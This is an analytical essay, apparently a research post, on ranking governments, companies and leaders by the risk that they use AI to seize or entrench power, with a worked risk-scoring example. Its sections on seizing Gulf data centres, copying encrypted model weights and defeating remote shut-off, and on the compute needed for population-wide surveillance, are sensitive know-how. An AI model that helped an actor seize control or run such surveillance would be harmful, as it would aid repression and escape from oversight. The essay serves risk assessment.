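Language models can do work that cameras and if-then rules cannot, such as recognising irony or summarising thousands of conversations. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 Chinese texts, which included instructions for a language model to flag politically and socially sensitive material. Some of the texts were complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. A filter for banned words would miss many such complaints, because they need not contain any. The system's stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term that usually refers to government censorship and propaganda, but the leak did not show who was running it.

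Chinese companies also build censorship into the models they offer the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. These refusals are partly the state's doing, because Chinese regulations require models to uphold "core socialist values", though companies everywhere train their models to refuse some requests. This censorship matters more as people use chatbots in place of search engines, because a chatbot can give a fluent answer that omits the sensitive part, while a search engine that hides a page still leaves others to find.

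Some of the best evidence on policing comes from officials who used an American product. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help proposing a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. In February 2026 OpenAI described another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on covert operations against the government's critics abroad, which seemed to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The requests are good evidence of what officials wanted but weaker evidence of what Chinese systems can do, since a police force with an excellent model of its own would have less reason to ask a foreign company for help.

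The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes Chinese authorities using AI throughout the criminal process, from surveillance to trial and prison. In 2024, a court in Shenzhen introduced a language model to help judges with their cases, including drafting documents. China's Supreme People's Court had said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases for them. Overworked judges might welcome such help, and consistent rulings can be fairer. But the party stands above the courts in China, and officials could use the same software to see which judges depart from the recommended result.

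Evidence on language models shows that officials are adopting them but doesn't show how much control officials gain from them. Facial recognition had been in use for years before Beraja and colleagues could measure its effect on protests.

### From record to risk

The strongest reason to rely on a regime's record is that a repressive state already has most of what it needs to use AI for repression. China has censors, surveillance budgets, companies used to supplying the police, and courts that rarely intervene. When a better model appears, an existing office can put it to work. A government without these institutions would have to change laws and find willing staff, which would give opponents time to object. Officials who have spent their careers treating petitioners as threats will also probably configure new software to flag them.

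A government's record of repression probably helps to predict how it will use AI surveillance, but not whether it will buy it. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found that 51% of advanced democracies used the technology, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more of it, and they have ordinary crimes to solve. Feldstein nevertheless thought autocracies were more likely to abuse it.

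A record of repression at home is also a weak guide to foreign conquest, as Current Affairs argued in objecting to Amodei's ranking. Mary Caprioli and Peter Trumbore, in *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes* (2006), did find that governments that abused their own people were more likely to use force first in disputes with other states. But that is an average over many countries, most of which lacked the means to conquer anyone. Capability and foreign policy should count for more in judging the danger a government poses to other countries, including when comparing a Chinese lead in AI with an American one. The record is mainly useful for judging what would happen to people already under a government's control, or to those it conquered.

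### Would a secure regime relax?

Some writers on the long-term future object that a repressive regime might become less repressive if AI made it impossible to overthrow. Autocrats repress people largely because they fear losing power, and Chinese police buy more surveillance just after unrest. A secure ruler would have less to fear. Drones might stop a violent uprising before it hurt anyone, and the ruler could then let people complain, publish and worship much more freely than today's autocrats do.

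Some historical evidence supports this. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released most of the prisoners in the Gulag, and terror on his scale never returned, although the Communist Party ruled for almost four more decades. However, they curbed the terror partly to protect themselves from one another, and they kept the censorship and the secret police. East Germany's experience also suggests that a regime can become less violent while watching people more closely.

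A regime's fear may not match the danger it faces. The CCP faced no realistic prospect of being overthrown from Xinjiang in 2017. Yet after several deadly attacks in the preceding years, it detained perhaps a million people, most of whom had nothing to do with the attacks. Better surveillance might make this worse by giving a regime more to fear. Amodei imagines a government using AI to list everyone who disagrees with it, even people who have never said so openly. A ruler who had not known about these people might feel less secure after reading the list.

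Governments also repress people for reasons other than fear. Much of what China has done in Xinjiang, such as restricting religious practice and the use of the Uyghur language in schools, looks like an attempt to change a culture. A government that wanted this for its own sake would find it easier if nobody could resist.

Oil states offer a partial test of how rulers behave when they need their people less. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and cross-national research finds that they violate personal integrity rights more than other governments do. Conflict over oil could explain part of the link, but the finding still suggests that rulers don't become less repressive when they depend less on their people. A state that earned its income from AI and robots would depend on its citizens even less than an oil state does.

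Once a repressive regime had become impossible to remove, which Stead and Hobbs call structural entrenchment, it might loosen some everyday controls. That would matter a great deal to the people living under them, but it is a poor reason to rank the regime as less dangerous. Their freedom would last only as long as the ruler allowed it, and they could do nothing if a successor took it away.

### Records abroad and clean records

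Indices of domestic repression make some democracies look better than they are. The Political Terror Scale counts only what state agents do inside the territory being rated, and its team says that a country's conduct abroad is often far worse. In 2024, Israel scored 4, 4 and 3, depending on the report, for conduct within its pre-1967 borders, and a worse 5, 5 and 4 for conduct in the Occupied Territories. The American score leaves out the secret prisons where the CIA held at least 119 people after 2001 and tortured some of them.

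The remedy is to rate conduct abroad separately, as the team now does for some occupied areas. This would affect Russia as well as democracies, since every score for the parts of Ukraine it occupies was 5. But it would usually make a bigger difference to democracies, because their scores at home leave more room to get worse. A democracy's conduct abroad also matters to people at home, because it shows what security agencies do where courts and voters have little influence. Tools meant for use abroad can also be used at home. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency, which exists to spy on foreigners, was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

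A clean record can also reflect a lack of opportunity. No AI company, for example, has ever had a police force with which to run a police state. A clean record should therefore be more reassuring if the actor could have acquired a bad one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that an actor would use AI repressively if it could. Suppose also that, among actors with past opportunities for repression, 90% of those that would use AI repressively already have a bad record, compared with 20% of those that wouldn't. A clean record then lowers the chance from 50% to about 11%. An actor that has never had the opportunity would have a clean record either way, so the chance stays at 50%.

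Long-established democracies fall in between. Their governments have had armies and intelligence services for generations and have mostly not used them to end elections, which is evidence of restraint. They have also abused them, as when the FBI spied on Martin Luther King and tried to destroy him. But no democratic government has had the means to watch everyone all the time with a small staff. Their past restraint may have come partly from good values and laws, and partly from the cost of hiring enough people to do the watching.

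## Do repressive states without leading AI companies matter?

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have records of repression and enough money to run advanced AI on a large scale, but neither has a company that builds frontier models. The UAE, for example, has held the human-rights activist Ahmed Mansoor in prison since 2017. Amodei ranks such states third, below China and the democracies, mainly because they depend on models that other countries' companies develop.

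### Running a model and advancing the frontier

Running a model takes chips, electricity, some engineers and a copy of its weights. Building a better one also takes researchers, training data and a lot of computing power for experiments. The UAE trains its own models, including Jais and K2 Think (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*), but neither is at the frontier. If the UAE seized a frontier model and could only run it, it would fall behind as other countries improved theirs.

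This distinction may not last. Amodei wrote in January that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. A government that seized such a system could use it for AI research and would no longer need a company's researchers to develop more advanced models. It would still be short of chips, and the original developer would have the same model and more computing power. But the gap between third place and first in his ranking would be much smaller than he suggests.

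### Data centres in the Gulf

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, announced during Donald Trump's visit in May 2025. The plan is for 5 gigawatts of data centres, which would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion. According to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*, the Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

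This data centre would be very large, and Amodei doubts that smaller ones pose much risk. Silicon UK cites an estimate that the first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip has the computing power of roughly two and a half H100s, the full one-gigawatt site would have about as much as Anthropic was using worldwide in December 2025.

The United States attaches conditions to the UAE's access to advanced chips. A preliminary deal in 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. G42 must also run its chips under a compliance scheme that the US Department of Commerce has approved, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI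 chip exports*.

In July 2026 the US Department of Commerce loosened its export rules to give the UAE government and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* says that the department must still approve each recipient by name. Only two Emirati companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, are approved, and Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts.

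In November the department began requiring new licences for AI chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The department chose these countries because it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted elsewhere. As a result, buyers in Brazil, a democracy, need licences that G42 does not.

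No part of the campus was clearly operating by late October. The first chips had arrived by May, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found it unclear how far the first gigawatt had progressed and described the rest as still only planned. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a possible target. Because of the war, officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites, some of them underground, with air defences.

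Saudi Arabia also plans large data centres. *从石油到人工智能*, an article in the Chinese edition of the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, reports that the state-backed company Humain has an agreement with Nvidia covering up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips.

### What a government could do with a seized data centre

The state could easily seize the building. Police could occupy it in an afternoon, and the national security adviser already controls the company constructing it.

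Taking the model would be harder. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load the weights onto machines there, but it could store them encrypted and keep the keys in another country. Recent Nvidia chips also have a mode designed to hide a model from whoever controls the building. If the company withdrew the keys in time, the government couldn't read the weights. But security researchers have repeatedly broken similar defences when they had physical access to the machines. A careful government would also try to copy the weights secretly, perhaps with an insider's help, before it seized anything.

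Remote shut-off works better on models than on chips. An operator can close accounts and disable its own software, as Anthropic did for all users of two models in June 2026. But Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so a government could wipe the machines and install a different model. The UAE's head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said in November that data centres need protection as "sovereign assets", and that this protection should extend to every vendor with remote access (Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach to power* (2026)). This is ordinary security advice, but a government that followed it would also know which connections to cut to prevent a remote shut-off.

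The chips would probably last for years without the manufacturer's help. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and none were replaced, 59% would still work after five years. But they would soon be a small part of the world's computing power. If the leading companies each quadrupled their computing power every year, a data centre that matched one company's entire supply when it was seized would equal only a sixteenth of that company's supply two years later.

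A seizure would also harm the UAE in other ways. The United States could stop selling it chips and freeze Emirati investments. The UAE's ambassador said those investments already total a trillion dollars, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The UAE also hosts American troops at an air base near the Stargate site. In peacetime the government would have far more to lose than to gain. That might change if the rulers expected to be overthrown, or if they believed the model could soon replace what they would lose.

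Putting pressure on the company would be easier than seizing the data centre. Stead and Hobbs note that an actor can take control of an AI system through policy or coercion as well as force. The Emirati state hosts OpenAI's data centre, is becoming one of its customers, and helped to fund the American Stargate project through the investment firm MGX. In November 2026 OpenAI made new agreements in Abu Dhabi, including one on AI in public administration, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the government later wanted a system to read intercepted messages, OpenAI could refuse, but it would risk a lot of money and equipment, so the government might get what it wanted without using force.

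### Should companies build there?

Amodei himself sees some case for building large data centres in these countries, particularly if companies from democracies control them, because the extra capacity could help democracies compete with China. Supporters also argue that the Gulf states will otherwise buy from China. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) quotes Amos Hochstein, a former American energy envoy, as saying that the US had "never been able to restrict technology" and should court allies who might fall into China's sphere of influence. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China is some evidence for this approach.

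The argument about capacity is weaker. A new data centre in the US can wait years for a grid connection, while Emirati state companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that most of the expense is computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, so cheaper land or labour makes little difference. It recommends that democracies pool their sites, electricity and capital instead. Pooling would probably be slower, though having to disperse and defend its sites has reduced the UAE's speed advantage.

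Critics in Washington worry that Chinese companies could get hold of the chips or rent time on them. There is also reason to doubt that the US government will enforce its conditions strictly. In the July rule, it promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, which had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company with ties to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026).

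Amodei concludes that "caution is warranted" with very large data centres in countries where the rule of law is weak. The American government's best safeguard is its control over future chip deliveries, since a country that wants more chips has a reason not to misuse the ones it has. But this control gives the government little influence over uses that need only the chips already delivered.

### Open-weight models

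A government with its own chips can download an open-weight model, train it to stop refusing requests, and run it where no foreign company can switch it off, so it doesn't need OpenAI's weights.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models that companies have released. The browser attacks suggest roughly how many, since GLM 5.3 carried out in November what only closed models had done in July, though in a somewhat different test. Open-weight models are further behind companies' unreleased models, but outsiders can't measure that gap well.

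A few months' lag could be decisive in a contest with another state, especially if AI research speeds up. It matters much less for repression at home, where a government only needs a model that is good enough for the task. The citizens it is watching don't have a better model, and although they can download the same one, they can't tap the telephone network or arrest anyone.

Today's open-weight models are probably capable enough for many tasks, such as sorting intercepted messages by political opinion, censoring posts that contain no banned words, running fake accounts and drafting charges against critics. Some tasks need much simpler technology. Police in Xinjiang relied heavily on simple if-then rules, and Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition reduced unrest in China before these models existed. By contrast, undermining another country's nuclear deterrent or breaking into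 its best-defended networks would probably require a frontier model.

The computing power needed for surveillance is also modest. Suppose a government recorded 20,000 words a day from each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents. That comes to about 290 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If one chip could process 10,000 tokens a second, about 340 chips could go through each day's recordings once within a day. Even if the analysis took ten times as much computing, it would need less than 4% of the chips in Stargate's first phase. Collecting the recordings would be a much bigger obstacle. These rough figures suggest that Amodei's reassurance about smaller data centres applies to conquest but not to surveillance.

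### Who buys surveillance AI from China?

Governments can also buy finished surveillance systems from abroad, which requires no frontier company and often no large data centre. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of this trade. It identifies 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related technology between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting countries and 136 importing ones. The researchers searched company websites and news reports, used software to extract the details, and had people check them. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

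The main results compare mature democracies with autocracies and weak democracies among the 100 largest economies. With wealth and distance accounted for, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to have sold surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no clear difference between the two groups, and neither did China's exports of most other advanced technologies. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern.

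Beraja and colleagues also say that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI in general, but they mean relative to those countries' imports of other advanced technologies. In absolute terms, mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals each, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5. After adjusting for wealth and distance, the two groups were about equally likely to buy from a given exporter.

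Unrest seems to increase purchases of Chinese surveillance AI abroad, as it does within China. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that the country bought the technology that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. The lower estimate falls just short of statistical significance. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, which suggests that governments were reacting to it. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and unrest did not increase purchases from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons, however, followed a similar pattern to imports of Chinese AI.

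Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused this, since a government that was becoming more repressive might both buy the technology and restrict elections. The decline was about as large, though less certain, in countries that bought American technology during unrest. Of the 21 countries that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. If the imports made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

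The study counts sales, so it cannot show how governments used what they bought or whether it worked. Its data also end in 2021, before language models could read and summarise a population's conversations. Later systems might spread differently, because a government can download an open-weight model without leaving a contract or press release for researchers to find.

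## How much depends on the individual leader?

Access to AI, political power and a record of repression are criteria for judging governments and companies, but a government can behave very differently under a new leader. Stalin, Khrushchev and Gorbachev led the same party and broadly shared an ideology, yet Stalin did far more harm than the other two. If AI lets one person rule without generals and officials who might refuse orders, that person's character and beliefs could matter even more, which is a reason to consider them as a fourth criterion.

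### The case for worrying about character

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that some personalities are especially dangerous in power. By "malevolent" they mean people who score very high on at least some of four traits, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- **Machiavellianism:** manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
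- **Narcissism:** an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration.
- **Psychopathy:** callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- **Sadism:** taking pleasure in other people's pain.

These traits tend to occur together and seem fairly stable over a lifetime. People have them to different degrees. Plenty of people flatter their boss, but very few would kill old friends to consolidate power, as Stalin did.

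Althaus and Baumann give two reasons why such people might be over-represented among the powerful. Machiavellians and narcissists often crave power and fame, so they try harder to get them. Their traits may also help them succeed, particularly during revolutions and other periods of lawlessness, when people who are reluctant to murder or betray anyone are at a disadvantage.

AI could increase the damage. A reckless head of an AI project might ignore signs that a system was getting out of control. A leader who readily makes threats might turn a dispute between AI powers into a war. A sadist could use advanced technology to cause more suffering than any torturer has before. A dictator with obedient AI might rule permanently, with nobody left to restrain him. Althaus and Baumann call these scenarios speculative and describe the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risks, such as war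 and extremism, as fairly weak.

### How common are such people at the top?

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of the general population are psychopaths. The estimate was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R, the standard clinical checklist, or a version of it, and 12.9% in samples from companies and professional organisations.

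That figure is weaker support for Althaus and Baumann than it seems, because it comes from three studies with 668 people in total, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. Only one of the three, on 203 American managers and executives, used the PCL-R. Another covered purchasing professionals, and the third covered an Australian advertising agency where almost half the participants were junior staff. The rate among university students was 8.1%, so the questionnaires may be measuring something milder than the traits of someone like Stalin.

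In 2019, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé examined whether psychopathic tendencies help people become leaders. They re-analysed 92 datasets and found weak correlations, according to Medical News Today. In the abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, they report that men with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, while for women there was almost no link. They conclude that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown". They seemed more concerned in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They thought the average chief executive was unlikely to be a psychopath, but that organisations were failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies.

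The pattern for narcissism is similar. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2014) found in *Narcissism and Leadership* that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but are no more effective in the role. Their extraversion seems to explain why they get chosen.

A weak correlation can still matter at the extremes. Suppose that psychopathic tendencies follow a bell curve, that 1.2% of people are above the threshold for psychopathy, and that the tendencies have a correlation of 0.1 with whatever makes people successful. Psychopaths would then make up about 2.3% of the most successful 1% of people, and about 3.8% of the most successful one in a million. That last share is roughly triple the rate in the general population, but still a small minority.

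There is less evidence about political leaders, who rarely agree to take personality tests, so researchers mostly ask experts to rate them. Althaus and Baumann cite one such study, in which politicians with autocratic tendencies scored significantly higher than the average politician on the first three dark traits. In another study they cite, American presidents with higher scores for altruism were less likely to use military force. Such ratings can be biased, because an expert who already considers someone an autocrat will probably also rate him as callous. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians, similarly, may notice nasty traits mainly in leaders who did great harm.

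### Does power change people?

If power makes people worse, choosing decent leaders gives less protection than it seems to. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested whether it does in 2015, using laboratory games in which leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group worse off overall. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and more freedom of choice. The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power made them behave worse too.

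Both explanations seem partly right, since character predicted how leaders behaved at first and power affected what they did later. Controlling small sums in a laboratory is very different from controlling an army or a frontier AI model. But the results suggest that it would be unwise to give anyone unchecked control of advanced AI just because they have behaved well so far.

### Fanaticism

A leader who is not selfish or cruel by temperament can still do terrible things. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus, Harris and colleagues, 2026) treats sincere but extreme belief as a separate danger. It defines a fanatic as somebody who is absolutely certain of an ideology, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and is willing to use any means, including brutal violence. Malevolent people are generally self-centred, so others can sometimes buy them off, whereas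 a fanatic may be willing to die for the cause and regard any compromise as betrayal. The leaders of fanatical movements have usually had malevolent traits as well, though many of their followers were ordinary people.

Althaus, Harris and colleagues consider fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. By their count, fanatics were responsible for 174 million of the 253 million deaths in the largest episodes of mass violence. These figures depend on debatable choices, which they acknowledge. For example, they count the Second World War as three separate atrocities, and leave out the famines in British India and during Mao's Great Leap Forward because they judge those deaths unintentional.

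The effect of beliefs is also hard to separate from the effect of political systems, since totalitarian governments caused almost 80% of the deaths attributed to fanatics. Althaus, Harris and colleagues reply that the beliefs usually came first. Hitler, for instance, published his racial theories in 1925, eight years before he took power.

Some readers of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* thought it was too lenient toward liberal states. One pointed to the massacre of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged and supported with intelligence. A co-author blamed fanatical anti-communism, and argued that liberal democracies at least have a free press, courts and elections to correct their mistakes. The point about democracies is fair, but blaming fanaticism implies that officials of a broadly liberal government can act like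 fanatics when they are frightened enough, which makes fanaticism less useful for sorting countries.

AI could make fanatics more dangerous by reducing their need for followers. Some AI researchers have hoped to avoid this by building systems that act on what their users would want if they knew more and had thought harder. Althaus, Harris and colleagues doubt that this would moderate a fanatic, because a fanatic's idea of a better self may be someone more devout and unwavering. An AI system that faithfully served such a person might help reshape the world to fit their ideology.

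Fanaticism adds little as a criterion for ranking today's governments. Althaus, Harris and colleagues consider only three clearly fanatical: those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, whose countries together account for about 0.5% of the world economy and have almost no chance of catching up in AI. They describe the Chinese Communist Party as authoritarian but say it long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy. The greater danger is that a fanatic might one day take over a country or company that already has advanced AI.

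### A survey on eternal punishment

Althaus, Harris and colleagues also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how many people hold views that would be catastrophic if AI could carry them out. They analysed the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met a few other conditions. Participants rated three statements about punishing people with extreme suffering forever.

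To screen out careless answers, the researchers counted only people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell doesn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people suffer forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
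| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion does not straightforwardly explain the results, since most people in China are atheist or agnostic. Support for creating hell correlated with a measure of sadism (0.25) and with answers to several questions about fanatical attitudes (0.26 to 0.37).

However, many participants contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample had passed the filters.

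One reader questioned the Chinese results online, citing a table in which a quarter of Chinese participants apparently thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. The table included almost all participants, attentive or not, and after filtering the 58% fell to 10%. The reader replied that if Chinese participants had been so much less careful than British and American ones, even their filtered answers were probably less reliable. Clare Harris, who analysed the data, answered that people choosing at random would be very unlikely to meet all three conditions, and that the main results held even without the filters. By a rough calculation, random answers would meet all three about 4% of the time, which is well below the reported figures but not negligible next to 11%.

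Comparisons between the countries are even less reliable, and ranking governments by these numbers would be a mistake. The researchers recruited British and American participants through one online platform and the others through a different one, and neither provided representative samples. If the 1,084 participants were spread evenly, there would be about 180 per country, and a result of 20% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

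The survey also provides no direct evidence about leaders. Many participants may only have meant that they hate evil people, and few would build a torture chamber. Althaus, Harris and colleagues respond that with sufficiently powerful AI, acting on such a wish might take no more effort than answering a survey question. This is the best reason to take the results seriously. A minority with horrifying wishes does little harm while nobody can fulfil them, but those wishes would matter a great deal if one of these people controlled an obedient superintelligence.

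### People or institutions?

Deaths in office provide some of the best evidence that individual leaders matter, because chance largely decides when they happen. In a 2005 study cited by Althaus and Baumann, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined 57 leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. They found that economic growth tended to change after the deaths of autocrats, but found no clear effect in democracies. Growth is not the same as repression or war, but the result suggests that institutions determine how much a leader's personality matters.

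This supports the main objection to a fourth criterion, that institutions matter more because they outlast leaders and limit them. An assessment of a president's character may be useless after the next election, while the army, courts and surveillance systems will still be there. But the objection assumes that somebody can replace the leader, and AI could make that much harder by preventing coups by insiders. AI could therefore make a leader's personality more important by weakening the institutions that now limit its effects.

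A more practical objection is that outsiders are bad at judging character. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Harry Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous people have enough self-control to hide what they are like. Such people can lie on questionnaires and charm the colleagues whom an assessor might interview. Psychologists mostly study psychopaths who were caught and imprisoned. Althaus and Baumann hope for tests that nobody can cheat, perhaps using brain scans, but these would require a lot of scientific progress.

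Political loyalties make judgements about who is malevolent less reliable. People readily see their opponents as malicious and overlook the misdeeds of their own side. A government with an official test for malevolence could use it to discredit its critics. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with schizophrenia and confined them to hospitals.

### Ranking offices instead of people

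For these reasons it makes more sense to rank offices, as Forethought does, than the people who currently hold them. The ranking should allow for the worst person who might plausibly get the job. Suppose each new leader of a country has a 4% chance of being a psychopath, close to the illustrative figure above. Over ten leaders, the chance of getting at least one psychopath is about a third. Regular elections limit how long such a leader stays, but they don't prevent one from taking office. An office is much more dangerous if its holder can use advanced AI without anyone else's agreement and nobody can remove them. That could describe a dictator, or a company founder who holds most of the voting shares.

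Judgments of character can still inform decisions about particular people, as long as they are based on what those people have done. Journalists and courts can check whether someone has ignored rulings, punished critics or refused to leave office after losing an election, without guessing whether they have a personality disorder. As with institutions, a clean record is less reassuring in someone who has never had much power to abuse, such as a young executive.

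Screening is more realistic for staff than for leaders. Candidates for a top-secret American clearance already accept interviews with their former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, and an AI project could ask the same of anyone with access to its strongest models. But the president of the United States gets access to classified information by winning the election and does not need a clearance.

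## How can the risks from different actors be scored and compared?

Access to AI, political power, a record of repression and the character of whoever might hold an office all affect how dangerous an actor is, but they do not add up to a ranking by themselves. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by their impact weighted by their likelihood, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For an actor who might use AI to seize or entrench power, it helps to break the likelihood into three steps:

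Risk = chance of sufficient access × chance of an attempt, given access × chance of success, given an attempt × harm if it succeeds

An actor has sufficient access if it can run or direct AI systems strong enough for a serious attempt. Harm can be scored on any scale, as long as the scale is the same for every actor. Here, 100 is the worst outcome considered.

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The chance of an attempt is therefore the chance that a president or chief executive would attempt a takeover if they had AI that could make it work, rather than the chance that they would attempt one today. An actor who seems harmless only because they lack the means should get a low score for access and a high one for attempt, and would become dangerous as soon as somebody supplied the means.

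The assessor also has to choose a period. Tom Davidson didn't specify one when he gave Filan a 10% chance of an American coup. In another interview, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. If that risk were constant, it would be less than 2% in any five-year period.

### What each criterion tells an assessor

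Amodei's three criteria each bear on several factors:

| Criterion | Access | Attempt | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | The main evidence | A large lead may tempt its holder | A larger lead overcomes more resistance | A lead over other countries lets the damage spread abroad |
| Political power | A government can compel companies or seize data centres | An officeholder can take legal steps at little personal risk | The actor already commands soldiers, police and officials | A bigger state rules more people |
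| History of repression | Little evidence | The main evidence | The surveillance and police apparatus already exists | Past conduct suggests how the actor would treat people |

An assessor can use one criterion for several factors if it provides different evidence for each. For example, a government's surveillance system makes an attempt more likely to succeed, and its past use of that system against peaceful critics suggests that it would be willing to try. But an assessor who finds a regime generally alarming may raise every factor for that same reason. Because the factors are multiplied, raising the likelihood of an attempt, the likelihood of success and the harm by half each makes the risk almost 3.4 times as large.

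Access and success are particularly easy to confuse. If an assessor defines sufficient access as a lead large enough to defeat any rival army, rival armies should not also lower the estimated chance of success. Only other obstacles should lower it, such as staff who refuse to help or an AI system that disobeys.

Stead and Hobbs describe a related complication they call "asymmetric advantage from AI". The same system can be more useful to one actor than to another because of what else the actor has. A government, for example, can combine AI with its security apparatus. A company with an identical model would have equal access but a lower chance of success. An assessor who raised both the government's access score and its chance of success because of its police would count the police twice.

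### A worked example

The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and do not describe any real country or company.

| Actor | Access | Attempt | Success | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repressive state with the second-best AI | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| Government of a leading democracy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80 | 2.8 |
| Leadership of an AI company | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.48 |
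| Repressive state that only hosts data centres | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.36 |

The state with the second-best AI has the highest risk score because it is eight times as likely as the democracy to make an attempt, although the democracy is almost three times as likely to get sufficient access. The company's leaders have nearly as much access as the democratic government, but they would rarely try and would usually fail. The state that hosts data centres would probably try if it had sufficient access, but it is unlikely to get it.

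Now suppose that export controls cut the repressive state's chance of sufficient access from 0.25 to 0.1, which lowers its risk to 4. Suppose also that the democracy elects a leader who despises the courts, which raises its chance of an attempt from 0.1 to 0.25 and its risk to 7. The democracy now ranks above the repressive state. Either change alone would have left the repressive state ahead, by 4 to 2.8 with only the export controls and by 10 to 7 with only the new leader. Two people could therefore agree about most of the table and still disagree about who is most dangerous.

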